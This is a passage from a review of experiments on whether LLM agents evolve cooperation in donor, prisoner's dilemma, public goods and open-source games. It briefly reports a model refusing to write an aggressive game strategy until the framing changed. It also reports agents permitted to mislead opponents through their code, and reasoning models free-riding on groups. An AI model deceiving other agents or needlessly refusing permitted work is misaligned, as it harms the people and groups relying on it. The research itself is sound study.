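*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) points out, however, that image scoring cannot distinguish an agent that refuses to help a free rider from one that exploits a generous partner, since both scores fall. Agents that help everyone never incur this penalty, so they can spread and let free riders in, as unconditional cooperators can among tit-for-tat players. The theorists Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight norms that avoid the problem by letting a donor in good standing keep that standing after refusing to help a recipient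 in bad standing. An observer therefore has to know how the recipient has behaved as well as what the donor did.

### How the donor game works

In Vallinder and Hughes's version, 12 agents running on the same model each start with 10 units of a resource. In each round, the software pairs them at random and makes one agent in each pair the donor. The donor chooses how many units to give up, and the recipient gets twice that number. Donors and recipients switch roles in the next round. The game lasts 12 rounds, but the agents aren't told this, so they cannot plan to stop giving in the last one.

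Before deciding, the donor sees how much the recipient gave away in the previous round, as a share of the recipient's holdings. It also sees what the recipient's partner in that round had given away one round earlier, and so on for up to three rounds. This is enough to tell whether a stingy recipient had been dealing with a stingy partner.

Suppose a donor with 74 units meets a recipient with 56. If the donor gives up 30 units, the recipient gets 60. The donor then has 44 units and the recipient 116, which raises their total from 130 to 160. The donor has lost 30 units, but its next partner will see that it gave away about 41% of its holdings and may reward it.

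The gains from giving compound, because recipients can pass on part of what they receive. If every agent gave away the same share of its holdings whenever it was the donor, the agents would finish with these average amounts:

| Share given away each time | Average holdings after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Final holdings are therefore a very uneven measure of cooperation. Raising donations from 50% to 80% multiplies average holdings by almost 14, while raising them from 0% to 20% adds only 27 units.

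The six agents with the most resources after the last round survived. Receiving in that round is an advantage, so Vallinder and Hughes had each generation play two games, with each agent receiving last in one of them, and ranked the agents by their average result. Six newcomers then read the survivors' strategies and scores, and Vallinder and Hughes prompted each newcomer to modify this advice into its own one-sentence strategy. Newcomers and survivors then played together, and the cycle continued for ten generations.

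### Three models, three outcomes

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models from 2024. On average, cooperation rose over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell for GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no steady trend, because in several runs cooperation rose for a while and then fell sharply.

The models' agents also accumulated very different amounts. In a shorter 2025 version of the paper, Vallinder and Hughes plot the runs on scales that go up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. By the calculation above, agents that always gave away a fifth of their holdings would have roughly 40 units. GPT-4o's decline was consistent across all five runs but very small in absolute terms, because its agents gave little from the beginning.

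Claude's average includes two runs in which cooperation did not grow. First-generation agents in those runs gave away an average of 44% and 47% of their holdings, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three runs where cooperation grew. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population is bound to end in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold.

This is plausible, but five runs are weak evidence for it. Even if initial generosity made no difference, the three most generous populations would be the three successful ones in one in ten such experiments. Vallinder and Hughes plotted ten more Claude runs, and it would be useful to compare first-generation donations with outcomes in those. A better test would set the initial donations deliberately, by giving the first generation strategies that start at 30%, 40%, 50% and so on. Two of the five runs failed, so Vallinder and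 Hughes's conclusion that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities" is too strong.

### What the strategies came to recommend

The strategies became longer and more complicated in all three models, but their advice diverged. One first-generation Claude agent planned to give 40% in the first round and then match the average of the donations it could see. A tenth-generation agent planned to "start with a 62% donation". After that, it would add together 76% of the recipient's last donation, 19% of the one before it in the chain and 5% of the one before that, then add 19 percentage points and cap the result at 89%. It would give less to recipients that had given less than 24%, but still at least a quarter of its holdings.

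Suppose this agent has 74 units and meets a recipient that gave away 60%, after two earlier donations of 50%. The formula gives 76.6%, or about 57 units. If the agent's next partner also has 74 units and uses the same formula, that partner will give the maximum of 89%, or 66 units, and the agent will receive double that, or 132. If the agent had given nothing, it would have received about 40. By giving 57 units, the agent therefore receives roughly 90 more in the next round than it would have by giving nothing. Giving generously benefits an agent as long as most other agents use a rule like this one.

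GPT-4o's agents became more guarded. In the first generation, one planned to "initially donate 20%", and another planned to start small and donate more when others seemed trustworthy. By the tenth generation, one planned to "start with a 1% donation to maximize initial resource conservation". Another would give 25% to recipients that had consistently donated 45% or more, smaller amounts to less generous ones, and nothing if the donations it could see averaged below 25%. Gemini's strategies changed less and seldom included numbers, though some later ones added a "dynamic forgiveness factor" for recipients that had begun to behave better.

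The Claude and GPT-4o rules are both conditionally cooperative by their wording, since both reward generosity. But an agent using the Claude rule usually gives back a larger share than it sees, while one using the GPT-4o rule gives back at most a little over half as much. If all 12 agents used the Claude rule, donations would climb to 89% even if everyone had started by giving nothing. Under the GPT-4o rule, donations would fall to zero within about six rounds even if everyone had started by giving everything. Neither population would set out to exploit anyone. GPT-4o's later strategies read as defensive, and Vallinder and Hughes describe its populations as increasingly untrusting and risk-averse.

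They also describe Claude's agents as developing intricate ways to punish free riders, some of which relied on how a recipient's partner had treated others. When they let donors see only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less for Claude, and Gemini's occasional improvements disappeared. Changing the multiplier on donations from 2 to 1.5 or 3 made no qualitative difference.

The longer record evidently helped, but probably not by letting agents recognise justified punishment. Under the tenth-generation Claude formula, a recipient gets more if its earlier partner was generous and less if that partner was stingy, so an agent that had refused to help a free rider would get no credit for it. The other two tenth-generation Claude strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print also count the earlier partner's generosity in the recipient's favour. These strategies better fit Vallinder and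 Hughes's alternative explanation, that an agent can learn from a longer record how generous the population is in general.

Some of the added detail had no effect. The same Claude strategy increases donations in "the final 14% of rounds", but the agents never know when the game is about to end. Another strategy is meant to change after round 15, but the game lasts only 12 rounds. Since the prompt asked newcomers to modify the advice, they may have kept adding clauses whether or not earlier ones had helped anyone win. Greater complexity is therefore poor evidence that the strategies were improving.

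### When donors can punish

In a second version of the game, donors could also spend *x* units to take 2*x* away from the recipient. In experiments with people, this kind of punishment can support cooperation. With Claude, average holdings rose somewhat and more of the five runs improved, although the runs still varied widely. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer, since each punishment reduced both agents' holdings. GPT-4o's agents punished in 1.65% of encounters, with little effect on the outcome.

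Claude's agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or between two and four times in total across all five runs. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use punishment to achieve higher scores, but so few punishments cannot have directly raised scores much. The threat of punishment may have been enough, because the prompt warned every agent that others might punish it. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same warning while preventing any punishment from taking effect. The improvement may also be due to chance, because the five runs varied so much.

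### Selection, reasoning or rewriting

Vallinder and Hughes examined the most successful run of each model to find out why cooperation grew. The average share given away rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. In six generations of the Claude run, the survivors had been more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations of the GPT-4o run. This suggests that selection favoured generous agents in Claude's population, though Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak.

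They also noticed that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. This could be a mutation bias, and even a small one could raise cooperation. Suppose survival were random, but newcomers gave away five percentage points more than the survivors on average. Since half the agents are replaced each time, the population's average would rise by 2.5 points per generation. After nine replacements, it would go from 50% to 72.5%, and average final holdings would grow from about 394 units to about 2,800. The result would look like successful cultural evolution, even though generous agents were no more likely to survive.

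Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They propose comparing newcomers' strategies against a fixed background population. A neutral condition like the one Pilgrim and colleagues later used would also help. Comparing models cannot replace such a control, because each model may add its own bias when it rewrites advice.

Cooperation could also rise because the agents know the rules. Every agent knows that its goal is to finish with as many units as possible and that the top half will survive. A newcomer also sees the scores of the strategies it reads. It can therefore work out which advice should succeed, or draw on what the model has learned about similar games, without any help from selection. That may be realistic, since people who adapt a successful strategy usually know what it is for. But rising cooperation could then reflect one model's reasoning about the game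 as much as anything passed down over ten generations.

Each population also used a single model. A generous Claude agent mostly met other Claude agents with similar strategies, the setting where generosity is most likely to benefit it. The experiment does not show how that agent would fare among GPT-4o agents, or which model's strategies would spread in a mixed population. Vallinder and Hughes also did not disturb an established population to see whether cooperation would recover. Cooperation rose and then crashed in some Gemini runs, so we can't assume that a Claude population still cooperating in the tenth generation would have continued to cooperate.

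### Newer models

The three models in the donor game are now old, and their ranking may not predict how newer models behave. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between generations of models as well as between providers. In the closest tests on newer models, agents don't inherit advice, so the tests show how well reputation works but not whether cooperation builds up over generations of agents.

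Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had eight models, mostly from 2025, play a donation game with no fixed end. They class four of the models as reasoning models and four as chat models. Donors could only help or refuse, and no pair met twice. In one condition, agents knew only their own experiences. In the other, each recipient posted a public message about its donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

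Without public messages, none of the reasoning models ever cooperated. Theory predicts this for self-interested agents, because no one else would know that they had cooperated. Among the chat models, GPT-4o mini cooperated 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%, while the other two never did. With public messages, cooperation rose to between 60% and 100% in all eight models. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 always cooperated, and o4-mini did so 98% of the time. The results for Gemini and two of the reasoning models varied widely across the five runs.

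Zhu and colleagues criticise the earlier donor game for having a fixed number of rounds. They prove that self-interested players who know which round is last should always defect, because there is no reason to give in the last round, so no reason to reward anyone in the round before, and so on back to the start. Vallinder and Hughes did not tell their agents how long the game would last, which weakens the objection, but it still suggests that the result might not survive a small change in the prompt. When Zhu and colleagues used a fixed length, their reasoning models mostly refused to help even with public messages, while some chat models still cooperated often.

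Newer models may also judge reputations differently. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) gave models short descriptions of people who had helped or refused to help others, and asked the models to judge them. Most model families were moving from image scoring toward simple standing, a norm under which people can refuse to help someone with a bad reputation without harming their own. That norm supports more cooperation when everyone agrees on who has a good reputation. Nearly all the models also judged people partly by their gender and apparent cultural background, so two people could get different reputations for the same behaviour.

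Other mechanisms may support cooperation more effectively than reputation does. *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, and compared four ways of changing this. Contracts that make payments depend on the outcome and mediators that decide for the players worked better than reputation or repeated play.

### A hundred generations in three languages

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* studied a larger population for much longer. Fifty GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network, using strategies written in English, French or Hindi. Over 100 generations, the software copied some strategies and altered the copies. Unlike in the donor game, agents could respond directly to how a partner had treated them.

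Cooperation persisted in all three languages and on every network, but its stability varied widely. Cooperation was highest on scale-free networks, where a few agents have many neighbours and most have only a few. It swung between extremes on complete networks, where every agent is linked to every other, and on star networks, where every link runs through one central agent. On most networks, agents that cooperated more also earned more, so selection would favour cooperation. This was not true of the complete and star networks, which may be why cooperation was unstable there. On a star, replacing the central agent's strategy also changes the game for all the other agents at once.

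GPT-4o agents can therefore sustain cooperation in some settings, even though their cooperation declined in the donor game. They may have done better here because they could reciprocate directly with their partners, but the two experiments also differ in population size, network, number of generations and how strategies were passed on. The effect of a network depends on the model. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024), cooperation among GPT-3.5 agents stayed at around 50% however large the benefit of cooperation was relative to the number of neighbours, while GPT-4 agents cooperated more when the network was sparse and the benefit was high.

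Results also differed by language. The French populations were the most volatile, the Hindi ones moved toward defection, and the English ones kept a balanced mix of strategies. A model can play differently in different languages without any inheritance, so these differences don't show that three cultures developed. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), where agents played a ten-round public goods game with no generations, cooperation tended to start higher and fall more smoothly with English prompts than with Vietnamese ones. GPT-4o may likewise tend to write less cooperative strategies in Hindi, or make them less cooperative each time it rewrites them. Running the Hindi populations with random copying would show how much of the move toward defection happens without selection, and translating their final strategies into English would show how much of it depends on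 the language the agents read.

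## Does cooperation win when successful agents are copied?

Newcomers in the donor game rewrote the advice they inherited, so Vallinder and Hughes could not separate the effect of selection from that of rewriting. Willis and colleagues avoided this problem by having the models write all their strategies before the evolution began. After that, only the number of players using each kind of strategy changed.

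### One step of the copying process

For each model and style of prompt, Willis and colleagues collected 25 strategies under each of the three instructions (aggressive, cooperative and neutral), which they call attitudes. They then set up populations of 12 players, each with an attitude. For every match, a player draws one of that attitude's 25 strategies at random, so copying can favour an attitude but not an individual strategy.

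The attitudes spread through a Moran process, a model of chance and selection in finite populations that Patrick Moran published in 1958. In each step, every player plays every other player. The software then picks one player to copy, with probability proportional to its total points. The copy replaces one player, with every player equally likely to be replaced. The steps repeat until only one attitude is left.

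With ChatGPT-4o's strategies from the simplest prompt, players earned these average points per round:

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive earns** | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| **Cooperative earns** | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| **Neutral earns** | 1.55 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Suppose the population starts with four players of each attitude. An aggressive player meets three other aggressive players, four cooperative ones and four neutral ones, and its averages add up to

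3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26 = 22.83.

The same sum gives 27.16 for a cooperative player, 27.13 for a neutral one, and 308.48 for all 12 players together. The chance that the software copies an aggressive player is therefore 4 × 22.83 ÷ 308.48, or 29.6%, compared with 33.3% if scores made no difference. The number of aggressive players rises if the software copies an aggressive player and replaces one of the eight non-aggressive players, which happens 19.7% of the time. It falls 23.5% of the time and otherwise stays the same. Each step is only slightly biased against aggression. The bias adds up over many steps, but chance can still make the whole population aggressive.

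If eight of the 12 players are aggressive, two are cooperative and two are neutral, an aggressive or neutral player totals 21.37 and a cooperative one 21.38. Because these totals are nearly equal, this mix lies almost exactly on the boundary between two basins of attraction. This is why, when Willis and colleagues started their runs from this mix, the share of runs that aggression won was about the same as its starting share of players.

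### The first benchmark

Willis and colleagues tried three styles of prompt. The simplest explained the game and asked for a strategy. In the second, the model also criticised its own strategy and rewrote it, which is called self-refinement. The third described a situation such as a trade negotiation without using the language of game theory, and the model later adapted its plan to the game. In some runs, errors gave each move a 10% chance of being the opposite of what the strategy had chosen.

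The table shows the percentage of the 100 runs in each condition that ended with only aggressive players. If attitude made no difference, the figures would be about 33% from an equal mix and 67% from an aggressive majority.

| | Equal mix | Equal mix, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT-4o, simple** | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| **ChatGPT-4o, self-refined** | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
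| **ChatGPT-4o, story** | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple** | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-refined** | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story** | 14% | 17% | 41% | 61% |

Aggression was at a disadvantage in most conditions, but Willis and colleagues warn of a significant risk of aggressive outcomes with self-refined ChatGPT-4o strategies, particularly when most agents start out aggressive. Aggression won 49% of the runs with an aggressive majority, or 63% with errors. Both figures are below its starting share, and without errors aggression won more often with the simple prompt. The runs that started from an equal mix support the warning better, since self-refinement raised aggressive outcomes there from 14% to 19% without errors and from 16% to 28% with them. Each condition had only 100 runs, so the increase from 14% to 19% could easily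 be chance.

Self-refinement raised the aggressive strategies' payoffs by making them cooperate more. Against a cooperative player, a ChatGPT-4o aggressive player earned 2.57 points a round, up from 2.09 with the simple prompt, and its partner earned 2.53, up from 1.55. Two aggressive players earned 2.20 each, up from 1.81, so a population of refined aggressive players is better off than one using the simple prompt's aggressive strategies. But the refined aggressive strategies still earned less than cooperative ones against every kind of opponent, including other aggressive players, so uniform aggression is not an attractor with these payoffs. Aggression won 49% of the runs because it had a large head start and the population was small enough for chance to affect the outcome.

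Errors increased aggressive outcomes in nearly every condition. When moves can't go wrong, a player that breaks a long run of mutual cooperation is surely trying to exploit its partner. Errors make the partner unsure of this, which Willis and colleagues suggest lets restrained aggression go unpunished. Errors also damaged cooperation. Claude's cooperative players earned almost 3 points a round against one another with the simple prompt, but only about 2 when moves could go wrong.

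Cooperation may also have won partly because the models are worse at writing aggressive strategies. In a separate tournament against 11 algorithms written by people, the cooperative and neutral strategies did well and most of the aggressive ones did poorly. When the story was about academics deciding whether to share their findings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy, so Willis and colleagues changed the characters to commercial engineers. A model that wrote better aggressive strategies might produce a different result in the same game.

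### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, running each condition 500 times. For runs without errors that started from an equal mix, the table shows how often the population ended all aggressive, all cooperative or all neutral, in that order.

| | Simple | Story | Self-refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2 / 49 / 49% | 5 / 48 / 47% | 23 / 39 / 38% |
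| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2 / 49 / 48% | 24 / 47 / 30% | 21 / 47 / 32% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14 / 42 / 45% | 19 / 43 / 38% | 27 / 40 / 33% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2 / 53 / 45% | 12 / 45 / 43% | 4 / 70 / 26% |

Cooperation was the most frequent outcome in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Zúñiga Bolívar first reported nine, but two of the strategy sets for Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be incomplete, with 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. The figures above include the corrected sets.

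Cooperation can be the most frequent outcome and still occur in fewer than half of runs. Self-refined Claude strategies, for example, became all cooperative in 39% of runs. Only two of the twelve combinations became all cooperative in more than half of their runs. Several of cooperation's leads over other outcomes are also too small to mean much, because with 500 runs each percentage has a standard error of about two points. Someone who deploys a single population gets only one run, and with self-refined Gemini 3.1 Pro strategies that run would have had about a one in four chance of ending in aggression.

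In most of these populations, neutral players behaved almost exactly like cooperative ones, so the split between cooperative and neutral outcomes matters less than it seems. If we count both together, 73% to 98% of runs ended without aggression. The same applies to the 70% for GPT-5.4 Mini, because its self-refined cooperative strategies gained mostly at the expense of neutral ones. Aggression won 4% of those runs, compared with 2% for the simple prompt.

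Zúñiga Bolívar divided the average payoff of aggressive players by that of cooperative players, giving equal weight to each kind of opponent, to measure how competitive aggression was. With the simple prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive players earned only 0.45 times as much as its cooperative players. Self-refinement raised this ratio for all four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratio rose from 0.61 to 0.91, and the share of aggressive outcomes when starting from an aggressive majority rose from 12% to 59%.

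When an aggressive majority played without errors, aggression's share was below its starting level of 67% in all twelve combinations, with a high of 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the story prompt. With errors, the share ranged from 52% to 77%. The two highest shares, 77% and 73%, were both for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the story prompt reached 70%, which is above the starting level by little more than chance could explain.

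The differences between models were often far larger than chance would produce. Zúñiga Bolívar points out that Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros also found Gemini models more aggressive and OpenAI models more cooperative in tournaments with a different design. But the company that trained a model may not be the cause of these differences. Each model turned its own strategies into code, so poor programming could look like a difference in strategy. The two Gemini models also differed a good deal from each other.

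The 500 runs also reused one set of strategies for each model and prompt. They give a precise estimate of how those strategies fare, but a second set from the same model might fare differently. One game is also not enough to rank companies by how cooperative their models are. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models here, while GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, was the least cooperative of three in the donor game.

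### Larger groups and a choice of models

Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent conflict with a larger experiment that Willis's group published in February 2026, in which newer models made collective outcomes worse. The experiment used a public goods game, a collective-risk dilemma and a common-pool game instead of the two-player game. Agents played in groups of 4 or 64 and could see how many of the others had cooperated, but not which ones.

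Each of the 512 simulated users in the population had chosen a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude (collective or selfish). After a round of games, users compared results and tended to copy the choices of those who had done better. A user could therefore change model as well as attitude, whereas each population in the earlier experiments used strategies from only one model.

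The table shows the share of users with a collective attitude at the end. It also shows welfare, which is 0% if the population earned the lowest total possible and 100% if it earned the highest. The figures are for users who played 16 games per generation. Results with four games per generation were much the same.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups of 4: collective share** | 40% | 19% | 54% |
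| **Groups of 4: welfare** | 63% | 57% | 90% |
| **Groups of 64: collective share** | 10% | 9% | 20% |
| **Groups of 64: welfare** | 4% | 23% | 14% |

In large groups, selfish attitudes dominated all three games, and the agents missed most of the possible gains from cooperation. In small groups, the outcome depended more on the game.

The group's published examples suggest why capable models can do so much damage when users tell them to favour individual gain. For each model, the researchers printed the selfish strategy closest to the average for the public goods game. All three strategies defect in the first round and contribute later only if enough other players have contributed. In a group made up only of such agents, no one ever contributes, because each waits for the others. A weaker model might write a "selfish" strategy that sometimes contributes without reason, which would leave the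 group better off.

An earlier version of the experiment, with six models and a different copying rule, fits this explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies, which consistently defected, won all 100 runs of the public goods game at both group sizes. Exploitative strategies from two older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, never won in any game. Ability also helped cooperation, since only Claude's collective strategies achieved the best possible result in the common-pool game at every group size. These results compare particular models, so they don't prove that a model becomes more harmful as it becomes more capable.

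Users' willingness to switch also mattered. A setting called selection strength determines how readily a user copies someone with a better result. A standard formula of this kind gives the probability of copying as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*βd*)),

where *d* is the difference in payoff and *β* is the selection strength. For a difference of half a point, the probability is 53% if *β* is 0.25 and 88% if *β* is 4. When the researchers raised *β* from 0.25 to 4, the collective share in small public goods groups fell from 53% to 18%.

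Selfish attitudes did not always make the population poorer. In small common-pool groups, the same change in selection strength reduced the collective share from 61% to 12%, but welfare rose from 83% to 94%. Gemini's selfish strategies had taken over, and in small groups they preserved the shared stock well even when everyone used them. An attitude's name is therefore an unreliable guide to how its strategies behave. In the same game, strategies written under the word "collective" were closer to the selfish strategies than to those written under "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial".

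### How the game moves the boundary

Changing the game or the group size can reverse the outcome, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose *n* players play a public goods game with a multiplier of *k*, and each player either keeps or contributes one unit in every round. Some players are strict reciprocators, who contribute in the first round and continue only as long as everyone else does. The rest never contribute.

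In the first round, a reciprocator gives up one unit and gets *k*/*n* of it back, so it loses 1 − *k*/*n* compared with a free rider. In every later round it gains *k* − 1 if all the other members of its group are reciprocators too. If a share *x* of a large population consists of reciprocators, the probability of such a group is *x*ⁿ⁻¹. Over *r* rounds, reciprocators therefore earn more than free riders when

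*x*ⁿ⁻¹ > (1 − *k*/*n*) ÷ [(*r* − 1)(*k* − 1)].

For ten rounds, reciprocators need to make up at least these shares of the population:

| | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups of 4** | 38% | 73% |
| **Groups of 64** | 97% | 99% |

A population split equally between reciprocators and free riders therefore evolves toward cooperation if it plays in groups of four with a multiplier of 2. If the groups grow to 64 or the multiplier falls to 1.2, the same population evolves toward free riding. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, by comparison, tit-for-tat can spread from a starting share of only about 6%.

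Group size has such a large effect because cooperators have to meet one another to benefit from cooperating. When half the population reciprocates, about one in 16 random groups of four contains only reciprocators. For groups of 64, it is about one in 18 billion billion. Many of the models' collective strategies tolerate a few free riders, but the free riders then earn more than the others in their group, and users copy them. A reciprocator who stops contributing also has less effect on a free rider's payoff in a large group. With a multiplier of 2, withdrawing one contribution lowers that payoff by half a unit in a group of four and by about 0.03 units in a group of 64.

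The starting mixes also differ. In the 12-player experiments, neutral players usually cooperate, so an "equal mix" of the three attitudes begins with about two thirds of the players behaving cooperatively. The simulated users had no neutral option. They could also switch models, so the most effective selfish strategies from any model could spread to everyone, whereas a population limited to one model has only the selfish strategies that model can write.

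Both results can therefore be right, even though cooperation wins most runs in one experiment and loses most in the other. Nobody has yet changed these conditions one at a time, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the copying rule or population size explains the difference. A good start would be to run the 12-player process on a public goods game, first in pairs and then in larger groups.

### Agents that can read one another's code

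In all these experiments, players judge one another by past moves. If agents submit programs, they can also let their opponents read the code before play begins. Game theorists call this an open-source game. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that when players can read each other's code, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, though mutual defection is still one too. For example, a program called CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If two players use CliqueBot and one switches to a program that defects, the remaining CliqueBot detects the different code and defects too, so the player who switched gets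 a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

This could almost eliminate the range of starting populations from which defection wins. In a large population, CliqueBot earns 3 against copies of itself and 1 against defectors, while defectors always earn 1. CliqueBot therefore earns more on average than defectors at any starting share above zero. Unlike tit-for-tat, it doesn't lose points by cooperating with a defector in the first round.

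CliqueBot is also so rigid that two versions differing by one space would defect against each other. A population could therefore split into groups that each cooperate only among themselves. Other programs avoid this by looking for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate. They can cooperate with programs whose code differs from theirs, and they are never exploited.

Analysing an opponent's code is harder in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other's code, in which analysis proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models may make analysis easier because they can interpret code and even strategies written in ordinary prose. The paper also argues that models which defect when they can't read an opponent's policy may cooperate conditionally when they can. If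 so, agents defect in one-off games partly because they can't read each other's policies.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand such code. They showed 12 models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

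Kimi-K2 agents then wrote programs under three objectives. One kind of agent aimed to maximise its score, another aimed to do so as cooperatively as possible, and the third could mislead its opponent, including through how it presented its code. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds. Before each new match, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and write a new one. During the match, each program could read the opponent's current code.

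Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which kind of agent would spread. They applied the replicator equation, under which a type's share of the population changes at the rate

share × (the type's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable, so which type wins depends on the starting mix. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation more often than the others but did not substantially outscore their opponents.

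In the Coin Game, by contrast, agents that simply maximised their scores took over every mixed population. Two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains one point for any coin, but taking a coin of the opponent's colour costs the opponent two points. If both players keep to their own colours, each coin adds a point to their combined score, but if they take both colours equally often, their gains and losses cancel out. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program, while cooperating on a grid requires reasoning about space and time.

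The programs may not have relied much on reading code, though. They used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and based their moves mainly on past play. The stable cooperation may come from ordinary reciprocity. Repeating the experiment with the code hidden would show how much transparency contributed. The evolution was also only calculated from the payoffs of three fixed types, with ten runs per pairing, so no agent could respond to the changing population by writing a new kind of program.

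## What leads a group of agents to exploit rather than cooperate?

Copying can make a population more exploitative even if no agent changes its strategy, because exploiters are copied more often. In a group with fixed membership, exploitation can grow only if members change their strategies. Whether they do depends on the model they run on, the goals in their instructions, and the group's institutions, meaning the rules that let agents reward, punish or bind one another.

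### Models that reason before answering

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) compared three reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, with four models that answer directly. Groups of seven agents on the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In every round, each agent got 20 tokens, joined one of two institutions and decided how many to put into that institution's pot. Each pot was multiplied by 1.6 and shared only among that institution's members.

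In one of the institutions, members could then use a separate allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from the recipient. The prompt included the rules but no goal for the agents.

| | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Joined the institution with sanctions |
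|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

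The four non-reasoning models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Over the 15 rounds, o1-mini's agents left the institution with sanctions and eventually stopped contributing. But o3-mini's agents never free rode at medium effort, and gave about half their tokens in every round regardless of what the others gave. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from single runs, while the others are averages of five.

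Agents in the declining groups were 32 percentage points more likely than those in the cooperative groups to justify a decision by citing game-theoretic equilibrium. One o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Nobody had given the agents that goal, so it came from the model.

High contributions did not guarantee high earnings. If nobody punished, the average agent would earn 40 tokens a round (including the allowance) plus 0.6 for each token of the average contribution. By that formula, o3-mini's agents at high effort would have earned 47.5 tokens, but they earned only 37, less than if they had neither contributed nor punished. Each token spent on punishment costs the punisher and its target four tokens in total, so punishment used up more than cooperation had produced. GPT-4o's agents hardly punished at all and earned 48.1, almost exactly what they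 would have earned with no punishment. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, unlike the people who played the original version of this game, who punished more often.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested how reasoning affects cooperation in a single model. GPT-4o played a public goods game once, in a group of four, and chose whether to give everything or nothing to a pot that would double. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33 when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first decision also reduced cooperation, by 57.7%.

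This is better evidence than a comparison of different models, but the content of the steps may matter more than their number. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in the example Li and Shirado describe, the last step is to "ensure self-interest". A chain that ended with the group's interest might have had the opposite effect.

Li and Shirado then compared models from four companies in the same game. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed.

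| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o and o1** | 96 | 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking** | 100 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3 and R1** | 23 | 0 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on** | 99 | 93 |

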